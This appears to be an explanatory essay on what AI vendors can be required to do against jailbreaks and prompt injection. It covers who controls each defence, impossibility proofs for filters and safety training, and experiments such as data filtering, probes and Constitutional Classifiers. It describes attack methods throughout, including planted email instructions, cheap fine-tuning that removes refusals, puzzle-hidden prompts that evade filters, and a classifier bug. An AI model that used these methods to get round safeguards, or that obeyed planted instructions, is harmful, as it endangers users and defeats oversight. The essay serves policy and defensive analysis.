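# What AI model vendors can be required to do against jailbreaks and prompt injection

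## Base models, jailbreaks, prompt injection and who controls each defence

Large language models are programs that generate text, computer code and commands for other software. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train and supply the most capable ones, and many other businesses build products on them. People attack these models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its vendor's rules forbid, such as helping with a chemical weapon. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the person using it. Vendors have defences against both attacks, but attackers still get past many of them. How much a law, a court or a customer can fairly demand of a vendor depends largely on who could have stopped the attack.

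### The model and the firm that builds on it

"Base model" has two meanings. Engineers use it for the network as it stands after pretraining, when it has learned to continue text from the internet but has not yet been trained to answer helpfully or to refuse. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on AI uses the term this way (NIST (2025)). Writers on law and policy often mean the finished product. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, treats "base model", "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as the same thing. Here "base model" means the model a vendor supplies for others to build on, including its safety training, and "pretrained model" means the earlier network. A rule that base models must refuse certain requests makes sense for a finished product but very little sense for a pretrained model, which has not been trained to refuse.

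For example, a small firm that sells an email assistant but cannot afford to train a model might rent one that runs on the vendor's computers. When a customer asks the assistant to answer a message, the firm's software sends the vendor its standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's request and the relevant emails together. The model returns text, which the software turns into a draft, a calendar entry or a sent reply. The firm is the deployer and its customer is the user. The model also receives text written by the people who email the customer, who need not have an account with the firm or the vendor.

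*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a service into five layers. The vendor runs the model, the systems that serve it, and the interface that checks accounts and bills for use. The firm runs the layer that assembles the text. The last layer covers what happens to the output, which in the example is also mostly up to the firm.

Legal texts use some of these words differently. Hacker and Holweg explain that under the EU's AI Act, a firm that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", and a "deployer" is roughly a professional user. The email firm would be a downstream provider, and a law office that bought the firm's assistant would be the deployer.

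### Who attacks whom

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can look alike, since both are text that makes a model misbehave. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The clearest way to distinguish them is by who the attacker is and who gets hurt.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Suppose a customer of the email firm coaxes the assistant into writing a convincing fraud letter, which the vendor's rules prohibit. The victim is whoever receives the letter. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider. Suppose someone sends the customer an email with hidden text directing the assistant to pass on the month's invoices. The victim is the customer, who has done nothing wrong. NIST makes the same distinction, describing a jailbreak as an attack by the primary user and indirect prompt injection as an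 attack by a third party, often at the user's expense. Zhou and colleagues found that research papers on jailbreaks assume a malicious user and an honest vendor, while those on injection assume a malicious third party and a harmless user.

Some cases fall between jailbreaks and prompt injection. A visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar, which *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts as a jailbreak. The visitor was the user, but the rules he overrode were the dealer's, and a vendor's safety policy is not about car prices. NIST calls it "direct prompt injection" when a user overrides the application's instructions. The security foundation OWASP has a broader 2026 definition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports as covering any input, even a legitimate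 user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition is sensible for an engineer securing an application but poor for assigning responsibility, because it puts the fraudster and the innocent owner of the mailbox in the same category. From here on, "prompt injection" without a qualifier therefore means planted text.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives everything in one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where programmers can mark text as data so that the machine never executes it. A language model has no such marking, and it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whether that came from the firm, the customer or a stranger.

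### Where the defences sit

Vendors and deployers can put defences in at least six places. The table shows who controls each one when the vendor hosts the model and when anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

| Place of the defence | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: leaving dangerous material out | Vendor | Vendor until release; afterwards anyone can train on more |
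| Safety training: teaching the model to refuse, or to ignore planted instructions | Vendor | Vendor until release; afterwards whoever runs the model |
| Classifiers: separate models that screen what goes in and out | Vendor; the deployer can add its own | Whoever runs the model |
| Account checks: identity, vetting, bans | Vendor for the deployer's account; deployer for its users | Deployer, for its own users only |
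| Monitoring: logs and responses to abuse | Vendor for traffic through its interface; deployer for its application | Deployer |
| Permissions: what the application can read and do | Deployer; the user decides what to connect and approve | Deployer and user, as before |

The user controls few of the defences. The email firm's customer can decline to connect a mailbox or, if the firm offers that option, choose to approve each message before it goes out. The customer cannot retrain the model and probably does not know which model the firm uses.

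Large AI companies already spread their safeguards across the model, the application and the monitoring around it, rather than relying on the base model alone, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). Zhou and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much of that work a customer could do without the vendor. They examined 50 published defences and found that a customer could adopt 20 without the vendor's cooperation, while the other 30 required it.

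That total is a poor guide here because many of the 30 are cryptographic or hardware schemes that protect customers from a dishonest vendor. Only 20 of the 50 defences concern the model's behaviour under attack. By the researchers' coding, a customer could run seven of the ten defences against planted content and five of the ten against hostile users. (One defence is in both groups, and another is in neither because it deals with malicious retraining.) These counts don't measure how well the defences work.

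Even so, having five defences against hostile users helps less than it might seem, because someone who wants a jailbreak can bypass the email firm and open his own account with the vendor. He is then the deployer, so he faces no deployer's filter. In an injection attack, the deployer and its customers are the targets, so they have good reason to keep the filters on. The case for placing the burden on the vendor is therefore stronger for jailbreaks than for injection.

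Defence against prompt injection depends heavily on permissions. David C relays the rule that a model should have no more privileges than a party while it is processing that party's text. A firm would not let a random correspondent operate its mail-sending tool, so an assistant reading that correspondent's email should not be able to operate it either. OWASP likewise advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's own defences and to limit the damage in advance. The vendor cannot do this for the firm because it does not decide what the assistant is connected to.

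Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whose component failed, and researchers disagree about how far it can be done. Hacker and Holweg regard any output as the joint product of vendor and customiser, but think their contributions can be separated. They propose keeping a copy of the unmodified model and rerunning the harmful case on it. If the original behaves well under standard test conditions, the fault reasonably lies with the customisation. Neumann and Singh are less hopeful, and borrow a comparison with soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong once they have all blended, and sometimes only the combination is bad.

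The email assistant shows how both could be right. If the firm has used its system prompt to instruct the model to carry out every request it finds in a message, rerunning the case without that prompt will expose the firm's mistake. But the model might resist planted text in the vendor's short tests and fail only when a long mailbox, several tools and the firm's ordinary instructions are combined. The rerun would then clear the vendor and shift the blame to a firm that had made no identifiable error.

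Hacker and Holweg also give an economic reason for starting with the vendor. The "least-cost avoider" principle places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and it may cost less for one vendor to act at the source than for a thousand deployers to act separately. This argument is persuasive for safety training but has little force for mailbox permissions, which only the deployer can set.

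### When anyone can download the weights

If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, perhaps to keep customers' mail on its own systems, it gains control over the model but takes on work the provider would otherwise do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says alignment training is the responsibility of the provider when the model is a hosted service and of the deployer when the weights are open. It adds that the same retraining that adds alignment can remove it.

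The main worry for jailbreaks is that people can remove a model's refusals altogether. NIST lists "model control", the ability to alter a model's parameters, as a distinct attacker power and notes that people can use it to do this. They then don't need a jailbreak in the usual sense. The vendor has no account to ban and no traffic to monitor. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. Its control is mostly limited to what it does before release, when it chooses the training data, does the safety training and decides whether to release the model at all.

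Hosted models can have this problem too, because some vendors let customers fine-tune them, meaning train them a little further on their own examples. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, this way with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Unlike with open weights, the vendor can inspect, restrict or withdraw a fine-tuning service, though attackers have found ways to disguise their training examples. Open weights can also affect other vendors, since attackers can develop a technique on a downloaded model and then try it on a hosted one. NIST notes that this sometimes works.

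### Three numbers

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the attacker gets the result they wanted. In InjecAgent, a prompt injection test that Zhou and colleagues cite, the rate was 24% against an agent running on GPT-4. That figure means little without knowing what the testers counted. If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), so testers could honestly report either 2% or 87% for the same defence. Rates also tend to rise when the attacker designs the attack around the particular defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

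A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

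A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Zhou and colleagues report that one version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. If, for illustration, 100 of those million requests were malicious, at least 3,700 of the extra refusals would be of harmless requests. Some of these would come from the email firm's customers, such as a request to summarise a message from a chemist. A vendor can always lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests, so a requirement that limits the attack success rate but not false positives encourages vendors to refuse so much that the product becomes useless.

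### Kinds of obligation

A vendor can be bound by statute, a duty of care, a contract or its own published promises. A statute applies whether or not the vendor agrees to it. The AI Act, for example, requires vendors of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A duty of care comes from the general law on carelessness, and courts usually apply it after someone has been harmed. Product liability is related, but it depends on whether the product was defective and does not require proof that anyone was careless. A contract binds the parties to it. Vendors also make voluntary public promises, for example in safety frameworks that state what safeguards they will have in place before releasing a model of a given capability. Hacker and Holweg observe that even voluntary codes have significant legal and practical consequences for the firms that adopt them.

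Who can bring a claim depends on the kind of obligation. When planted text causes the customer's invoices to leak, the customer can claim under its contract with the email firm, and the firm under its contract with the vendor, if the terms allow it. The recipient of the fraud letter written with a jailbroken model has no contract with anyone involved, so only a statute or a duty of care is likely to help. The provider may also have a contract claim against the attacker. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* describes jailbreaking as a likely breach of the provider's terms of use, because it deliberately disables security barriers. If the attacker is an anonymous fraudster, however, the breach gives the provider little beyond the right to close the account.

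### Duty of result and duty of effort

Any of these obligations can require either an outcome or an effort to achieve it. Lawyers in the French tradition call the first an *obligation de résultat* and the second an *obligation de moyens*. A courier owes delivery of a parcel, while a surgeon owes competent treatment but not a cure. The distinction affects what the injured party must prove. The courier's customer need only show that the parcel did not arrive, whereas the patient must show what the surgeon should have done and did not do. Some duties of effort list the steps required, while others ask for "reasonable" steps and leave a court to decide what those were.

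For the email assistant, a duty of result might require that no planted instruction ever cause the model to disclose a customer's mail. A duty of effort might require the vendor to train the model against planted instructions, test it with adaptive attacks before release and repair reported weaknesses within a fixed time. David C's post counts against a duty of result, because it describes injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove and advises buyers to beware of anyone claiming to "stop" it. A vendor could still accept such a duty, but it would in effect be insuring its customers, which is different from being required to do good engineering.

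A duty of result need not demand perfection, however. It could require an attack success rate below 1% on a named test, which a vendor can check before release. Some defences can even meet an absolute requirement. The email firm can guarantee that its assistant never sends a message without the customer's click, because ordinary software, not the model, enforces the rule. Zhou and colleagues describe defences of this sort as giving guarantees that hold whether or not the model resists the injection. The restriction makes the assistant less flexible, since it cannot answer email unattended, which may be exactly what the customer wanted it to do.

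Drafters sometimes combine the two duties. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, which Timm and colleagues set out, would require developers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", which is a duty of effort. The same sentence also requires that no known or readily discoverable jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get operational help with weapons or cyberattacks, which is a duty of result. A vendor could meet the first requirement by installing every safeguard in common use and still fail the second, so a regulator who borrowed the wording would have to decide which requirement was binding.

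## Proofs about the limits of resistance

A duty of result makes little sense if nobody can achieve the result. Since 2023 several groups have published mathematical arguments that no language model, or no filter around one, can stop every attack. Real models meet the assumptions behind these arguments to varying degrees. Most of them show only that a successful attack exists, not that someone could find it.

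### A short prompt that undoes safety training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Safety training reduces the bad source's share, α. They prove that unless α is exactly zero, some prompt makes the model behave like the bad source.

The proof needs Bayes' rule and a simple fact about averages. Let good(s) and bad(s) be the probability of a text s under each source. The model's own probability for the text is

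P(s) = α · bad(s) + (1 − α) · good(s).

Once the model has read s as a prompt, the shares change, because text that is typical of the bad source raises the bad source's share. By Bayes' rule, the good source is left with

(1 − α) · good(s) / [α · bad(s) + (1 − α) · good(s)],

which is smaller than (1/α) · good(s)/bad(s).

The main assumption is that the two sources are distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence of text drawn from the bad source adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of bad(s)/good(s). After n sentences this logarithm averages more than βn, so at least one text of n sentences has good(s)/bad(s) below e^(−βn). With that text as the prompt, the good source's share is below e^(−βn)/α, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

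Behaviour scores run from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), so the two sources differ by at most 2, and the model's expected score is within 2e^(−βn)/α of the bad source's. To bring that gap down to ε, the prompt needs about

n = [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 2] / β

sentences. (The published bound has log 4 in place of log 2.)

The number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad source much rarer helps vendors little. For Meta's Llama models, on behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough if the bad source's share is one in 66 million, and seven are enough if further training cuts that share to one in ten trillion. Having the model write 1,000 answers and sending only the best one would add less than a sentence and a half.

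Any model can be described as a mixture of two sources, so that part of the argument is easy to accept. The assumption that the sources are distinguishable is harder to accept, because it requires the bad source to stay bad after every prompt and never come to resemble the good one. If the training data included many conversations in which a refusal follows hostile text, hostile text would be likely under the good source too, and a hostile prompt would no longer shift the two sources' shares very much.

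In the experiment, Llama 2 13B chat began behaving badly after a few sentences despite its safety training. Nobody can extract the bad source from a model, so the researchers used a second model, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. But the experiment tested a 2023 model and a mild behaviour, and the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, not pages of correct technical instructions.

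The theorem does not apply if α is zero, meaning the model cannot produce the behaviour at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes removing a dangerous capability entirely as the ideal, but says this has so far been technically hard to achieve and may do too much damage to legitimate uses.

### Filters around the model

If the model can't be trusted to refuse, a vendor can screen its inputs and outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. A filter that had to recognise all malware by its behaviour would need such a procedure. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which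 have limited memory.

Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code, and that a coded answer is as forbidden as the original if the reader can decode it. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, such as a weather report, some code turns the first into the second. The filter can't determine which codes the reader has, so it must block the weather report in case it is the forbidden text in coded form. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

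This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. A code that turns one weather report into bomb instructions has to contain the instructions already, so the person holding it learns nothing from the model. The realistic threat is a general-purpose cipher, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers would usually have to rely on one. Ciphered text often looks odd enough to block. A vendor could also restrict the model to a list of approved answers, which gives a guarantee but removes most of the reason for having a language model.

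They also point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces of a harmful answer in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Even a perfect judge of single answers would miss this. They conclude that vendors should treat misuse as a security problem and manage it with access controls and monitoring.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that filters have to be cheaper to run than the model they protect. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that anyone can open, but only after a set number of computing steps. In one version, opening the puzzle means squaring a number t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of n and can use them to take a shortcut.

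Suppose a filter can run 1,000 steps per prompt, the model can run a million, and solving a puzzle takes 100,000. The model can recover a message hidden in the puzzle, but the filter can't. The rest of the proof shows that a prompt containing such a puzzle can be indistinguishable from an innocent one to any filter that runs far fewer steps than the model.

The theorem shows only that the attack works on some model, and the model in the proof is built to find the puzzle, solve it and obey. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem contrived. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. But filters do run with less computing power than the models they protect. Quanta Magazine also describes a later experiment, led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, that exploited this difference by much simpler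 means and got forbidden answers past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, but in that proof they define harm so that only someone who solves a puzzle can see it. They agree that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the answer itself.

Neither result covers a filter that can read the model's internal signals. The vendor of a hosted model can build such a filter, but a firm that rents the model, like the email firm in the earlier example, usually can't. These results are therefore stronger evidence against filters that deployers add than against filters that vendors build in.

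Two further results are narrower than their publicity suggests. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. Each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if its score is below a threshold. If the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, because safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper therefore can't make every prompt safe. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the theory. But a prompt at the threshold is barely unsafe, and showing that clearly dangerous prompts get through requires further conditions. Bhatt and colleagues say their result doesn't cover classifiers that simply block prompts, which can treat similar prompts very differently. They also exclude safety training and output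 filters.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them. This practical conclusion may well be right, but the proof doesn't establish it. The unprovable statement is that every program producing a certain prompt is longer than n bits, which concerns program length rather than harm. A guardrail that refuses every prompt couldn't prove that statement either, yet no attack would get past it.

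### Telling instructions from data

For prompt injection, the matching question is whether a model can keep its instructions separate from the material it reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses the notation F(p‖d) for the single stream of text described earlier, where F is the model, p the prompt and d the data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue in three steps that such a model can't guarantee that it will keep instructions separate from data. First, trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping internal signals. If TV measures how different the two sets of signals are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), even the best guess about a signal's source is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), which is 5% at TV = 0.9. Second, the untrusted text feeds into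 the same calculation that decides whether to refuse or to use a tool. Third, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways while training covers a finite number, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee the same on the rest.

Pant and colleagues' conclusion that no guarantee is possible follows from the overlap, which they assume for the model's deeper layers and support with measurements. But at one point their proof treats the lack of a guarantee from training as proof that the model fails. That doesn't follow, because a model might treat every rewording correctly even if training can't guarantee it. Both small models they tested refused the harmful request in all five attacks.

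Existing detectors seem to draw the distinction poorly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three of them scored a planted but harmlessly worded instruction between 0.003 and 0.070, where 1 means a certain attack. They apparently respond to harmful content, and a request to forward last month's invoices contains none. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate missed almost every injected tool output, although it had caught nearly all the injections in an older benchmark at the same setting.

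The proof by Pant and colleagues doesn't apply to designs that enforce the separation between instructions and data, such as ordinary software that decides which tools the model may use. They also cite *ASIDE* (2025), which gives data a different internal representation from instructions and improves separation even without special safety training. But labelling text as data doesn't force the model to ignore instructions in it, so this is evidence of progress rather than a guarantee.

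### From existence to cost

Suppose each attempt at an attack costs one cent. If one attempt in a million succeeds, an attacker should expect to spend about $10,000. If one in a trillion succeeds, the expected cost is $10 billion. An attack exists in both cases, but ordinary criminals could afford to break only the first product. A universal jailbreak lowers the cost per attacker, since many people can share the $10,000.

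Wolf and colleagues' proof comes closest to showing that an attack is practical. Finding their prompt by blind search would be hopeless, because 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷⁰ combinations. But with one more assumption, they prove that most long enough texts from the bad source will work, so an attacker with a good stand-in for that source needs little searching. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can build a good enough stand-in for expert weapons advice, which is an empirical question. Ball and colleagues' prompts take little computation to make but require the specially built model. Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt, as NIST, where he works, pointed out when it publicised the paper in June 2026.

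Some researchers have instead tried to measure how much computing the search takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by the computing power an attacker needs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that with one defence, SmoothLLM, the attacker has to do most of the computing, though the model becomes somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. *TwinGate* (2026) gives bounds for a system that looks for forbidden requests split into pieces. In its analysis, each earlier piece rules out a share γ of the possible next ones, so a random candidate for piece i escapes notice with a probability proportional to (1 − γ)^(i−1). If γ were one half, the eleventh piece would be about a thousand times harder to find than the first. The bound depends on assumptions about the detector, and some attacks still got through in the tests.

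The obvious reply to all the impossibility proofs is that other kinds of security also depend on attacks being difficult, not impossible. RSA encryption is breakable in principle, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* estimates that ordinary computers would need trillions of years to break it. Ball and colleagues' own theorem assumes that nobody can open a time-lock puzzle early. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data ends up running as code. Engineers spent about three decades adding defences against buffer overflows, and although attackers found ways round several of them, together the defences made attacks much harder.

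This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proofs make defence pointless, but it is less reassuring about present models. A longer RSA key requires a little more computation from its owner and enormously more from an attacker, while no one has shown that defenders of language models can gain a similar advantage. An estimate of how much work an attack takes also holds only until someone finds a better method. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a quantum computer break RSA efficiently.

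### Which duties survive the proofs

No vendor could show in advance that it had met an absolute duty never to be jailbroken, unless its product refused everything or gave only approved answers. The proofs give legislators good reason not to require vendors to guarantee resistance through training and filters alone, though they don't show that every real model will fail.

The proofs do not rule out a limited duty of result. A regulator could require that skilled testers with a stated budget find no universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours. The theorems have no bearing on whether a vendor can pass such a test. Choosing the budget is harder. Shah and colleagues say that testing can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. The proofs also allow an absolute duty on permissions, such as the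 email firm's rule that nothing goes out without the customer's click.

A duty of effort fits the proofs more easily, provided that it continues after release. According to NIST, Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one turns up, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks take more resources than attackers have. A vendor that tested only once would fall short of this, and it couldn't excuse an easy, well-known jailbreak by citing a theorem that some jailbreak must exist. For open-weight models, most of the effort has to come before release.

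## Experiments on making models resist jailbreaks

The proofs do not show how much work a jailbreak takes in practice. Researchers have measured this for defences at every stage, from a model's training text to the separate models that screen its answers. Most experiments concern chemical or biological weapons, where a single successful attack could do the most damage.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

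A jailbreak can't get a model to explain from memory how to grow a dangerous virus if the model never learned how. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with sensitive biology removed.

To build their filter, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on sensitive topics, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the documents, or about 35 million. Even the version that used the most computing added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

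The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons work but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would get 25%. In a harder version, in which the models never saw the possible answers side by side, the score fell from 36% to 24%, which is no better than guessing. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. On a broad test of 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, or only to 44.8% when the classifier reviewed the documents used in the last phase of training.

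Filters of this kind also have false positives, which are harmless documents rather than harmless requests. The blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive documents in one test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. Sensitive documents made up more than a third of that test set but are far rarer on the web, so most of what the strict filter removed from the training data was probably harmless.

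Removing a whole document from the training data wastes usable text if only a few sentences are sensitive. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents filtered out, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small. The token-filtered models also responded better than the unfiltered model to training in refusing medical questions, which eases the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know.

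Filtering training data gives little protection if someone supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant research abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An assistant that can search the web could find such an abstract itself. The vendor of a hosted model could use this weakness to serve vetted researchers, by giving only them access to a database of sensitive material.

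Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from existing studies that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little to stop toxic language or a general willingness to help with harm. One attempt to use it on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody yet knows how well it would work against hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

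### Safety training

Most vendors rely on safety training. Typically, the developer collects forbidden requests, has the model answer them, scores the answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Traditionally, refusals score high. OpenAI introduced a variant called "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025, which rewards the most useful answer that stays within the rules. If someone asks about a toxic gas, the model can explain why it is dangerous and how to air the room, but leave out how to make it. This should avoid some pointless refusals, but it makes jailbreaks harder to count, because testers have to decide how much detail in a partial answer is too much.

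Safety training alone did little to prevent harmful answers in an experiment by Anthropic's researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a sample of prompts that people had written to attack Claude. A version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier that screens prompts lowered it to 2%, and adding another that screens answers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training, since people had written these prompts to defeat a model that already had it. The 16% is also low for a model without safeguards, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

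Safety training works best against attacks that developers already know about. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports that a famous role-play attack succeeded on 95% of requests against Vicuna, a 2023 model, but on 1% or fewer against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An attack that disguises the request still succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4 when allowed 36 attempts per request.

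Circuit breaking, a stronger method, trains the model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal signals. O'Brien and colleagues found that it resisted hostile prompts about as well as data filtering. It also stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do, so the two methods complement each other.

### Monitoring internal signals

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. A linear probe is a monitor that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results into a single score for how harmful the conversation looks. Developers find the weights by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

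In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word wouldn't set it off. Some conversations start innocently and turn harmful later, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag the innocent openings too. To avoid this, they concentrated the training on the passages where the probe's score was highest.

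A probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it blocked harmless science questions more often. The attacks came from a stored collection, so nobody had designed them to fool this probe. Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

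### Choosing a threshold

Probes and classifiers produce a score, and the vendor has to decide how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Here is an invented example with ten requests, scored from 0 (surely harmless) to 1 (surely harmful):

- Four harmful requests score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30.
- Six harmless requests score 0.70, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

The harmless request at 0.70 might come from a toxicologist asking about antidotes to nerve agents, and the harmful one at 0.30 might come from an attacker who has hidden his purpose well.

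| Block at or above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, because the classifier gives the toxicologist a higher score than the hidden attacker. To reduce both at once, the vendor needs a better classifier.

In real traffic the trade-off is usually much worse, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a lower threshold might catch 98 of them instead of 90 but raise the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.40%. The vendor would then stop eight more harmful requests and block about 3,500 more harmless ones, or roughly 440 for each additional harmful request stopped. This could well be worthwhile if the eight requests are about biological weapons, but hardly if they are for insulting poems.

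### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most thoroughly documented defence of this kind. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. Its rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers for each category. The researchers have these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and also have a model invent new attacks.

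They use all this text, along with harmless conversations, to train two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's request. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on public multi-turn chat logs by at most 0.5 percentage points.

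For the first big test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

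But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too restrictive to sell in practice. The test showed that a vendor can make universal jailbreaks very hard to find if it accepts that many refusals. It also revealed a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Such a bug would help an attacker as much as a weak classifier would.

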